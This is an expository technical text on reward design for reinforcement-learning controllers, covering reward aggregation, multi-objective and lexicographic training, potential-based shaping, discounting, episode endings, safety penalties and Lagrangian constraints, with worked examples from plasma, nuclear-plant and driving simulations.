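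$$S = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}}, \qquad \beta = -5.$$

Each term $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\beta$ is 0, $S$ is the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ becomes more negative, $S$ approaches the smallest term. Tracey and colleagues use a version that also gives each term its own weight.

A controller with terms of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.70, but its smooth minimum $S$ is only about 0.35 because the worst term gets 91% of the weight. A second controller with 0.6 on all three terms gets 0.60 under both rules, so it ranks below the first controller by the average but above it by the smooth minimum. If 0.3 means a temperature near the limit, the smooth minimum gives the safer ranking.

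If the first controller's two good terms improve from 0.9 to 1.0 and its third stays at 0.3, $S$ falls from 0.354 to 0.340, even though the controller is now better on two objectives and no worse on the third.

This happens because raising a term has two effects. It raises the value being averaged, but it also moves weight from that term to the worse ones. The derivative contains both:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_k} = \frac{e^{\beta x_k}}{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}}\,\bigl[\,1 + \beta\,(x_k - S)\,\bigr].$$

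For negative $\beta$, the bracket is negative whenever

$$x_k > S + \frac{1}{|\beta|}.$$

Improving the worst term always raises the reward, but with $\beta = -5$, improving any term more than 0.2 above the smooth minimum lowers it.

The smooth minimum $S$ rewards improvement in any term up to 0.2 above $S$ and penalizes improvement beyond that, although Adishchev and colleagues write that it only rewards improvement in the worst objective. If the third term is stuck at 0.3, the reward is highest, at 0.393, when the other two are about 0.59. Perfect scores on both would give 0.340. So when one objective is out of reach, the reward gives the controller an incentive to do worse on the others.

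The smooth minimum might have contributed to the large shape and current errors in the snowflake task when Tracey and colleagues used a narrow X-point reward from the start. With two equally weighted terms and $\beta = -5$, improving one term can lower the combined reward. If the X-point term is 0 and the shape term rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward falls from 0.038 to 0.014. However, a controller that can't form the snowflake would probably have a poor shape under any reward.

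A value of $\beta$ between −1 and 0 removes the fault for terms between 0 and 1, but it also removes most of the benefit. At $\beta = -1$ the first controller scores 0.61 and is again ahead of the balanced one. It is better to change the formula. The plain minimum never falls when a term improves, but it ignores every term except the worst, and its gradient jumps when a different term becomes the worst. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a smooth function called mellowmax,

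$$M = \frac{1}{\omega}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega x_i}\right),$$

for combining the estimated values of actions. They showed that it never decreases when one of its inputs rises, and that it approaches the minimum as $\omega$ goes to minus infinity. It could therefore replace the smooth minimum in a reward.

| Terms | Average | Smooth minimum, β = −5 | Mellowmax, ω = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
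| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.354 | 0.501 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.340 | 0.508 |
| 0.59, 0.59, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.393 | 0.443 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Mellowmax puts all four rows in a sensible order, but it is more lenient at the same setting. Scoring the first row at about 0.35 requires an $\omega$ of about −20, and at that value improving the two good terms has almost no effect on the reward. A designer who wants the controller to learn several skills at once may prefer the milder setting.

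In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) use smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which ranks controllers exactly as mellowmax does when the weights are equal. They found a fixed smoothness setting hard to tune because the scale of the terms shifts as the controller learns, so their algorithm adjusts the smoothness during training. When improving one objective would harm another, the algorithm makes the function smoother and closer to a weighted sum.

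Their method applies the function to returns over whole episodes, while the fusion rewards apply the smooth minimum at every step. The two can rank controllers differently. Suppose a controller scores 1 and 0 on two terms for half its steps, and 0 and 1 for the other half. Each term averages 0.5 over the episode, so the first method ranks it above a controller that scores a steady 0.4 on both. But its minimum at every step is 0, so the step-by-step version ranks it lower. The step-by-step version is the one to use when a hard limit must hold at every moment of a run.

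All of these functions still need the terms to be on a common scale, because the scaling determines which term counts as the worst. The terms in the EAST reward have equal weight, but the shape term is still about 0.9 when a boundary point is 20 cm off, the error at which the episode ends. The plasma current term falls to 0.5 before its own cut-off, so it can lower the reward much more.

### A weight sweep for the emergency cooldown

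In *Adaptive Reward Shaping via Meta Reinforcement Learning for NPP Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung and Lee (2026) tested how much the reward weights matter in the emergency cooldown task, where the target and the limit are both 55.6 °C per hour. The reward subtracts a penalty for the squared distance from the target, and a second penalty for the same squared distance when cooling is too fast. The weights on the two penalties add up to 1. The table gives results for the last ten training episodes at each setting, in a fast, simplified simulator of a nuclear plant.

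| Weight on overshoot | Squared overshoot | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.355 ± 0.063 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.362 ± 0.029 | 79.2 ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.356 ± 0.049 | 81.0 ± 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.342 ± 0.060 | 81.1 ± 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.312 ± 0.062 | 81.7 ± 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,533 ± 69 |

The spreads don't support Seoung and Lee's conclusion that overshoot falls meaningfully once its weight reaches 0.6. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten episodes, the drop from 0.356 to 0.342 is 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.024. At a weight of 0.8, overshoot is 0.046 below the average of the three lowest weights, which is about two standard errors and so borderline. Even this overstates the evidence, because episodes at the end of one training run use almost the same controller, and Seoung and Lee don't mention repeating the training with other random seeds. The only clear change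 comes when the tracking term is removed.

The difference in scale between the two terms helps explain why the weights had so little effect. The tracking term is about 80 and the overshoot term about 0.35. Even with a tracking weight of 0.2, a controller that doubled its overshoot would get a higher reward if doing so reduced the tracking error by 2%. The two terms would contribute equally at an overshoot weight of about 0.996, but the sweep included no values between 0.8 and 1.0.

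Much of the tracking error may also be unavoidable. The measured cooling rate is a 30-minute average that presumably starts near zero. If it rose steadily to the target over the first 19 minutes of the four-hour run and then stayed there, the mean squared error would still be about 80.

Changing the weights in the sweep alters only the penalty for cooling too slowly, which falls from full strength to zero across the six settings, although the labels suggest otherwise. Cooling too fast counts in both terms, and the weights add up to 1, so the penalty for a given overshoot stays the same. The runs also differed in more than their weights, because training added a guidance reward whose shape a second network adjusted.

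In the last setting, the reward does not penalize cooling too slowly. The controller never went over the limit, but its mean squared error of 1,533 corresponds to a typical shortfall of 39 °C per hour from a target of 55.6. The procedure makes the plant safe by cooling the reactor quickly, which this "safety only" controller would fail to do.

### What a weighted score can leave out

A weighted sum causes a similar problem when people use it to judge finished controllers. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-evaluated a well-known learned controller for service orchestration, the task of deciding how many copies of a program to run as demand changes. The controller's published cost score gives a weight of 0.90 to meeting the promised service level, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to reconfigurations. Under normal conditions, the learned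 controller made about 1,500 reconfigurations in each test window, while a simple threshold controller made 56.

That is about 27 times as many, but with a weight of 0.01 it hardly affects the score. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold controller's lead grew from 99 to 487 cost units. The low weight hid the size of the difference, but no weight they tried changed the winner in any of their comparisons. In a plant, though, a valve that moves 27 times as often would wear out much sooner. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting each measure separately so that readers can apply their own weights. The same advice applies to approving a controller, since an engineer can't recover the separate measures from a total.

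### Training a set of controllers

Multi-objective training keeps the reward terms separate and produces a set of controllers with different trade-offs, so designers can put off choosing weights until after training. It aims to find controllers that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other controller does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The results of these controllers form the *Pareto front*.

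Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a single network to drive a simulated truck on a motorway. The reward has three weighted terms, and the network takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change its driving style without retraining. The first term is the revenue for arriving minus the cost of a collision, the second is the driver's wages, and the third is the cost of energy. All three are in money, so they share a common scale, and equal weights correspond to total cost. Unequal weights make sense if wages or electricity prices change, but lowering the weight on the first term also reduces the penalty for a collision.

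Pathare and colleagues tried 500 weightings with five episodes each and kept only those with no collisions, because a truck that crashes early spends little on wages and energy and would look like one of the cheapest options. But five episodes are far too few to establish safety. A controller that crashes on 10% of its runs has a 59% chance of completing five without a collision. Showing a crash rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a collision, so testing all 500 weightings would take 15 million runs. An engineer would have to choose a shortlist by cost and then run new safety tests on those. The researchers also kept a rule-based filter that blocks unsafe lane changes, and they found fewer collision-free trade-offs without it.

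Varying the weights in a weighted sum can also miss some trade-offs. Suppose three controllers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. For any non-negative weights that sum to 1, the third controller's weighted score is 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so the weighted sum never selects the balanced controller. Murillo-González and colleagues give this as a main reason for using smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which can select that controller.

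Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this gap disappears if controllers may act at random. A controller that tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide which of the first two to copy averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced one. However, it completely fails one objective on every run. That may be fine if the criterion is an average over many runs, but not if every run has to be acceptable.

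Researchers also disagree about whether an engineer can train first and pick out the safe controllers later. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes this as easy. Li and colleagues show that it doesn't work in general, because the best safe controller may be worse on every objective than some unsafe one. For the vessel, suppose controller X scores 90 on both output and economy but peaks at 93 °C, while Y scores 85 on both and peaks at 88 °C. Training discards Y because X scores higher on both objectives. The engineer then rejects X for exceeding the 90 °C limit, so no controller remains. If peak temperature is also an objective, Y stays on the Pareto front, and picking out the safe controllers later can work. But making safety an objective doesn't guarantee a safe controller, since the outcome depends on the chosen weighting. Li and colleagues therefore make safety a constraint.

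The usual methods also have to treat the objectives separately from the start of training, which is inconvenient if a team has already trained controllers for single goals. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) builds the Pareto front afterwards from those controllers, using their stored data and critics. In five simulated robot tasks, it produced fronts comparable to those of established methods with 0.001% as much new experience, when all methods started from the same controllers. That figure presumably excludes the training of the original controllers.

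### Putting the objectives in strict order

Some trade-offs between objectives are unacceptable at any ratio. Few people would accept a collision in exchange for a gain in comfort, however large. Priority-ordered training, also called lexicographic training, optimises the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose among controllers that do equally well on the first.

Taken literally, this rule would almost never let the second objective count, because two controllers for a noisy machine almost never have exactly the same failure rate. Even a difference of one failure in a billion runs would determine which controller is chosen. The designer therefore needs to set a failure rate below which controllers are treated as equally good on the first objective.

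*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold when training from recorded data. The first phase minimises a safety cost, and the second maximises reward among controllers whose expected cost is below a set limit. In simulated robot and driving tasks, this reduced safety violations and improved performance compared with other methods. The method still needs a weight, because the second phase could undo what the controller learned in the first. To prevent this, it adds a weighted penalty on cost, which increases automatically whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The limit applies to average cost, so a controller with rare but severe failures can still satisfy it.

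*LPPG-RL* (2025) enforces the priority order within each network update by looking for a change that respects the higher priorities before improving a lower one. It needs no hand-picked weights. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* also rescales each objective's gradient by its recent size, so changing an objective's units hardly affects the update's direction.

The cooldown sweep shows why the second objective and the threshold both matter. Training the controller on overshoot alone amounted to optimizing only the first priority. If many controllers can keep overshoot at zero, a second stage could choose the one that cools fastest. If noise means that only very slow cooling can keep overshoot at exactly zero, a strict ordering would again select the controller that barely cools the reactor, and someone would have to set a threshold for how much overshoot the vessel can tolerate.

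## Guidance rewards, time horizon and episode endings

Suppose the vessel's reward is 100 for bringing the contents back to within 1 °C of the target, minus 1 for each step. This is close to what the operator wants, but an untrained controller may never reach the target and so never receive the 100. The designer could start with a wide reward and narrow it later, as in the snowflake task, or add a guidance reward for progress, which researchers call reward shaping.

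A progress reward can change which controller is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with four positions in a row leading to a goal. The final move into the goal earns 100, and every other move loses 1. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each of the three earlier moves towards the goal. A controller can now step forward for a gain of 2 and back for a loss of 1, and repeat this forever. Going straight to the goal earns 106 in total, but moving back and forth earns more than that after a little over 200 moves.

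Klassen also quotes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a controller to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The remedy is to penalize the controller for moving away by the same amount it is rewarded for moving closer. In the four-position example, a backward step then gives a reward of −4, and each round trip totals −2, the same as without the guidance.

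### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted guidance rewards add up to

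$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, when the controller arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the controller. In an endless run with bounded potentials and $\gamma < 1$, the term containing the last potential shrinks to zero. The guidance then adds the same amount to every controller's return, so it can't change how the controllers rank.

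For the vessel, suppose the potential is minus the temperature error, $\gamma = 0.98$, and the temperature starts 10 °C from the 80 °C target. A controller that stays 10 °C off forever collects a reward of 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 10. A controller that goes straight to the target and stays there also collects 10, but gets most of it early, when it helps learning.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of guidance based on single steps is safe in every environment, although other forms can be safe in particular ones. Even leaving $\gamma$ out of the formula breaks the guarantee, because this adds a reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ for being in each state.

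Under the theorem, shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of controllers, even where that ranking conflicts with the evaluation criteria. If the original reward ranks a controller that overheats the vessel above a safe one, no choice of potential function can reverse the order.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. In principle, the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, because the best action then earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner had not converged after 100,000 steps when its initial value estimates were all 1 or all −1, but initial estimates of 0.01 worked well. Initial estimates are harder to set in a neural network, but adding a constant to the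 potential of every non-terminal state can have a similar effect to changing them.

A smooth potential sometimes gives the wrong signal on small steps. In the vessel example, when the temperature is 10 °C from its target, a controller could let it drift another 0.2 °C away in one step and still earn a small positive guidance reward. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up training only marginally but were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary guidance rewards.

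### Potentials at the end of an episode

When an episode stops, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains, and it depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With guidance, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the ending with the lower reward is worth more whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends solves this problem.

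This can cause a temporary problem. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that entering a terminal state can earn a positive guidance reward even when the ending is bad. If the vessel's potential is minus the error, a run that ends at 90 °C gets back about 10 in guidance reward on its last step. The total guidance is still the same for every run, so the best controller doesn't change, but early in training the learner may favour the runaway. Setting the potential to 10 minus the error avoids this, because it is then already zero at the limit.

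### A learned potential for a pressurizer

Designers may not know a good potential in advance, so some methods adjust it during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the terms still cancel if each state's potential is the value it had when the controller visited that state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to improve a potential throughout training.

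Bahrpeyma (2026) is more cautious in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Many algorithms store past steps and reuse them. If a stored step combines an old potential for the state it left with a new potential for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is sound at any given moment, but the learner then faces a series of different problems as the potential changes. Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming that shaping preserves the original task's best controller when the potential depends on the learner's progress.

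Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, used a changing potential in a nuclear plant simulator. The task was to bring the water level in the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates the pressure of a reactor's coolant, to 50% from about 70% or about 30%. The task reward adds 10 when the level is within 1 percentage point of the target and subtracts penalties for squared error and for squared undershoot below 50%.

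The potential is a five-point curve that depends on the water level. Every ten episodes, an outer learner uses the recent tracking error and limit violations to choose a new curve. The researchers tried four weightings of these two measures in each direction, training for about 10,000 episodes with each. The table shows averages over the last 200 episodes.

| Direction | Tracking : violation weight | Mean squared error | Violation |
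|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1:0 | 303.5 | 1.414 (undershoot) |
| Down | 1:10 | 266.8 | 0.011 (undershoot) |
| Down | 1:20 | 293.2 | 0.517 (undershoot) |
| Down | 1:30 | 270.9 | 0.188 (undershoot) |
| Up | 1:0 | 50.7 | 4.056 (undershoot) |
| Up | 1:10 | 67.6 | 3.655 (undershoot) |
| Up | 1:20 | 88.4 | 2.904 (undershoot) |
| Up | 1:30 | 94.1 | 1.432 (overshoot) |

When the level had to be lowered, the 1:10 setting did best on both measures. But undershoot rose again at 1:20 and fell at 1:30, which looks more like chance than an effect of the weights, and Seoung and Lee don't report repeating the training. The errors are also large. If they are averages over whole runs, a level that fell steadily from 70% to 50% over the four hours would have an error of about 133, half that of the best controller. The level apparently spent much of the run far above 50%, where undershoot is impossible.

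When the level was rising, undershoot fell as its weight increased from 0 to 20, while tracking error rose. Seoung and Lee extend this trend to the 1:30 setting and say it had the lowest violation, but their figure for that setting measures overshoot, so it can't be compared with the other three. Overshoot is arguably the more relevant measure for a rising level, but the table gives it for only one setting.

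The paper concludes that the learned guidance speeds up training, but all eight experiments used it, so there is no run without it for comparison.

The invariance theorem only partly covers this use. The researchers store only the task reward and add the guidance when they update the critic. If both potentials in each step come from the current curve, the theorem holds for each curve separately. But a new curve can shift the correct value of a state by as much as 10, and the critic has to adjust every ten episodes.

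The paper doesn't mention setting the potential to zero when an episode ends. An episode ends if the level falls below 17%, and at that level the average final curve for the downward 1:10 setting gives a scaled potential of about 3.6. Without a correction, the total reward for an episode that collapsed there would include a discounted part of that potential as a bonus.

The theorem also conflicts with part of Seoung and Lee's explanation. In the 1:10 settings, the outer learner put the curve's peak at 54.9% for the falling level and 45.8% for the rising level. Seoung and Lee suggest that this offset makes the controller slow down in time to stop at 50%. If the theorem applies, moving the peak can't change how the best controller behaves, only how easily training finds it. Any lasting effect would mean that training was incomplete or that one of the theorem's conditions wasn't met.

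### The discount factor as a time horizon

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead consequences influence the controller. The weights on successive rewards, $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which engineers use as a rough horizon in steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps ahead counts for 5%.

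The horizon in seconds depends on the control step. The EAST plasma controller from Adishchev and colleagues acts every millisecond, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 milliseconds. For the vessel, with a step every five seconds, the same value gives just over eight minutes.

Discounting can favor commands that cause large losses beyond the horizon. Suppose a command saves 1 unit of reward now and causes a loss of 10 later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the command increases the discounted return if the loss comes more than 229 steps later. Those steps take less than a quarter of a second at EAST's control rate and 19 minutes for the vessel. A controller trained this way could save cooling water now and cause a temperature rise 20 minutes later that loses much more reward than the water saved.

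Adishchev and colleagues faced this problem with fuelling. Coil currents respond within milliseconds, but the plasma's density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve, and they note that the effect appears far beyond the usual horizon. Even so, in two of their three example runs the controller held density to within 0.1 to 0.15 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre of a target between 2 and 3 × 10¹⁹. The horizon cuts off gradually, and the faster part of the response falls inside it.

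Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps, but the critic must then estimate larger sums that include more distant rewards. A longer control step covers more time with the same $\gamma$, but makes the controller slower to react. The designer can also reward an early sign of the later problem, such as the vessel's wall temperature. A potential can help the controller learn about delayed effects sooner, but it can't extend the horizon, because it preserves the ranking of policies by discounted return.

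### When crashing pays

Ending an episode also stops all later rewards. Suppose a controller receives a reward of −1 per step, has 100 steps left, and can end the episode at once by crashing, for a reward of −50. Without discounting, continuing gives a return of −100, so crashing is better. Crashing is still better with $\gamma = 0.99$, where continuing gives about −63, but with $\gamma = 0.98$ continuing gives about −43 and becomes the better choice.

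If the loss per step never exceeds $c$, a crash penalty larger than $c/(1-\gamma)$ is always enough to make continuing better than crashing. For a loss of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, this threshold is 100. For the vessel, squared error reaches 100 per step at the temperature limit, so with $\gamma = 0.98$ the threshold is 5,000.

Large or frequent penalties can make learning harder. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) discusses simulated cars that carry on after a collision but receive a penalty. Early in training, cars hit things far more often than they reach their goals, so the value estimates can become too pessimistic and discourage acceleration. If a collision instead ends the run with no penalty, only cars that avoid collisions can reach the goal, but most early runs then provide almost no signal.

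The pressurizer's task reward, as printed, has no penalty for letting the level collapse. Only the outer learner's score includes one, and a valid potential can't pass that penalty on to the controller. The controller therefore has an incentive to end the run if it is stuck far from 50%, but to continue if it is holding the level near the target, where it receives 10 per step.

### When waiting pays

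A positive reward per step encourages a controller to prolong the episode. If it earns 1 per step for staying safe and 50 for completing its task, which ends the episode, then with 100 steps left it earns more by waiting than by finishing immediately.

A single reward function can contain both mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an example from an earlier study of simulated city driving. Every 100 milliseconds, the car loses 0.1 and gains a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5 m/s. Above that speed, it gains less. A collision subtracts 10, leaving the lane subtracts 1, and either ends the run. Reaching the destination also ends the run, with no bonus.

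A blocked car makes a decision every 400 milliseconds and loses 0.4 in reward each time. With the study's $\gamma$ of 0.99, waiting for more than about 12 seconds loses more reward than a collision, and waiting for little more than a second loses more than leaving the lane. A car travelling at 5 metres per second with 40 seconds left would give up about 1,240 in discounted reward by arriving. The reward therefore favours crashing or leaving the lane over a long wait, and it favours delaying arrival, though a trained car might never learn to do either.

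Adishchev and colleagues dealt with a similar incentive to wait. Their plasma starts in contact with the wall and has to change to a "diverted" shape, in which magnetic fields keep its edge off the wall. A controller could get a good reward without ever attempting this risky change, so they added 1 to the reward at every step after the change.

Suppose good tracking gives a reward of 0.8 per step in either shape, and a failed attempt ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a long run, staying against the wall is worth 80. Success is also worth 80 without the bonus, so any risk of failure makes staying the better choice. The bonus raises the value of success to 180, which makes the attempt better if it works more than 44% of the time. The controller can't collect the bonus again by repeating the change, because losing the diverted shape ends the episode.

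In 1,024 simulated tests, the controller reached the diverted shape in 86% of cases and kept it to the end in 58%. The bonus is not potential-based, and it changed the controller's objective. With almost all the saved versions of the controller, the plasma stretched much faster around the transition than its targets specified. Adishchev and colleagues attribute this partly to the bonus, which makes the other reward terms matter less at that point. If the criteria had required accurate shape tracking throughout, the bonus would have helped the controller complete the task while contributing to its failure on that test.

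### Time limits

Training episodes often end because they reach a time limit. The software interface *Gymnasium* (2024) calls this *truncation*, and uses *termination* for episodes that end because of the state the plant has reached. No rewards follow termination, but after truncation the algorithm should add an estimate of the rewards the controller would have received by continuing.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a grid task in which a learner that treated the time limit as a real ending failed to find the best policy for unlimited time. Adishchev and colleagues treat their 1.2-second limit as truncation rather than a real ending. Seoung and Lee list both their four-hour limit and level collapse as ways an episode can terminate. If their code treats the two alike, the same water level has a different value early and late in a run, and the controller can't tell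 which value applies because its inputs don't include the time.

The right guidance reward at a time limit also depends on whether the algorithm estimates the reward that would have followed. Grześ recommends setting the final potential to zero even when an episode stops at a time limit, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is right if the algorithm counts nothing after the cut-off. If it adds an estimate of future reward, that estimate already includes minus the final potential, which cancels the potential added by the last guidance reward, so the designer should leave the final potential as it is.

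## Constraints and safety filters in place of penalties

The crash penalties in the last section put a safety limit into the reward. A designer can also make the limit a separate constraint during training, or enforce it while the machine runs, either with a filter that corrects dangerous commands or by allowing only controllers that respect the limit. A penalty suits a limit that a good controller never has to break, while a constraint suits a requirement stated as a number, such as a failure rate. Run-time enforcement suits a limit that must hold even if training went wrong.

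### When a large enough penalty works

A crash penalty large enough to make continuing better than crashing immediately may still be too small to deter a mistake that causes a crash only later, because discounting reduces the penalty's weight at the time of the mistake.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty can still be enough. They separate the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, a set known as the *viability kernel*, from the states where failure has become certain. Suppose the plant is deterministic and certain failure always arrives within $T_f$ steps. Then any penalty larger than

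$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

makes every optimal controller safe from every state in the kernel, and as good as the best safe controller. Here $R_U$ is the highest reward available once failure is certain. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the best safe controller earns from any state in the kernel.

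Suppose the vessel's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.98$. If a doomed vessel always passes 90 °C within five minutes, or 60 steps, a penalty of 123 is enough. If the vessel can take half an hour, the formula gives about 73,500. The designer can shorten the delay by penalizing an earlier sign of failure. If every vessel that reaches 87 °C is bound to reach 90 °C, and reaches 87 °C within a minute of becoming doomed, a penalty of 17 at 87 °C is enough.

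The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold its altitude. When they rewarded only the exact resting state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn that reward while already bound to crash or drift away.

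The formula needs quantities that an engineer seldom knows. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a cruder one for a deterministic plant with $n$ states and no negative rewards apart from the penalty:

$$p = \frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}.$$

They trained networks to switch simulated vehicles between an experimental controller and a safe one, and replaced $n$ with the length of the longest episode. For 400 steps and $\gamma = 0.995$, the penalty is about 1,500 times the largest reward. For plants with random transitions, their penalty also divides by the probability of the least likely path. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.01, the worst-case estimate over 400 steps exceeds $10^{800}$, too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

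Both results describe optimal controllers, which a trained network only approximates. The correct value of a state drops abruptly at the edge of the viability kernel, but a network tends to smooth out the drop, so near the edge it can underestimate the value of safe states and overestimate the value of doomed ones. Massiani and colleagues call it an open question whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in this case. They also warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best. In one of the tasks from Miller and colleagues, the network needed 1,024 units per layer to become safe, twice as many as in the others. The researchers also tested the networks after each round of training and chose among the safe ones, so the penalty wasn't the only safeguard.

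A penalty also can't specify a tolerated failure rate. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a risky command earns 1 and leads to failure, a safe command earns 0, and the best permitted controller chooses the risky command 10% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.1, the optimal controller always chooses the risky command if the penalty is below 10 and never chooses it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all controllers score the same, including the one that always fails. Real plants have noise, so their criteria are usually rates, such as at most 1 run in 10,000 above 90 °C.

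### Training under a constraint

Constrained training states the limit directly. The designer defines a *cost*, separate from the reward, such as 1 for every step above 88 °C, and a ceiling $d$ on its expected total. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected total cost. The usual method combines the two in a *Lagrangian*,

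$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training:

1. Run the current controller for a batch of episodes and estimate $J_C$.
2. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K_I(J_C - d)\bigr)$, where $K_I$ sets how fast it changes.
3. Adjust the network to increase $J - \lambda J_C$.
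4. Repeat.

$\lambda$ rises when the cost exceeds the ceiling, making the controller more cautious, and falls when the cost is below the ceiling, allowing the controller to pursue more reward.

This process tends to oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the multiplier acts as a PID controller without the proportional and derivative terms, so it responds only to accumulated error. When the cost comes down to the ceiling, $\lambda$ is still large from the earlier violations and keeps pushing the cost down. The cost then falls well below the ceiling, $\lambda$ shrinks, and the violations return.

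Their remedy adds a proportional term, which responds to the present violation, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising. The table shows the effect of the proportional term for an invented sequence of costs, with a ceiling of 20, $K_I = 0.05$ and a proportional strength of 0.1.

| Cost | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
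| 30 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

When the cost reaches the ceiling, $\lambda$ is at its peak if only the integral term is used, but has already been falling for two updates if the proportional term is added. In simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term damped most of the oscillation without much loss of return. Raising $K_I$ instead also removed the oscillation, but $\lambda$ then swung between extremes and the return dropped. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the ceiling.

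Oscillation can occur even when the cost is measured without noise. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed controller, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best response is to set $\lambda$ to one extreme or the other. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes the response change smoothly.

Constraint violations during training in a simulator harm no one. But the final network may be saved while the constraint cost is above its limit, so an engineer has to measure the saved controller's cost.

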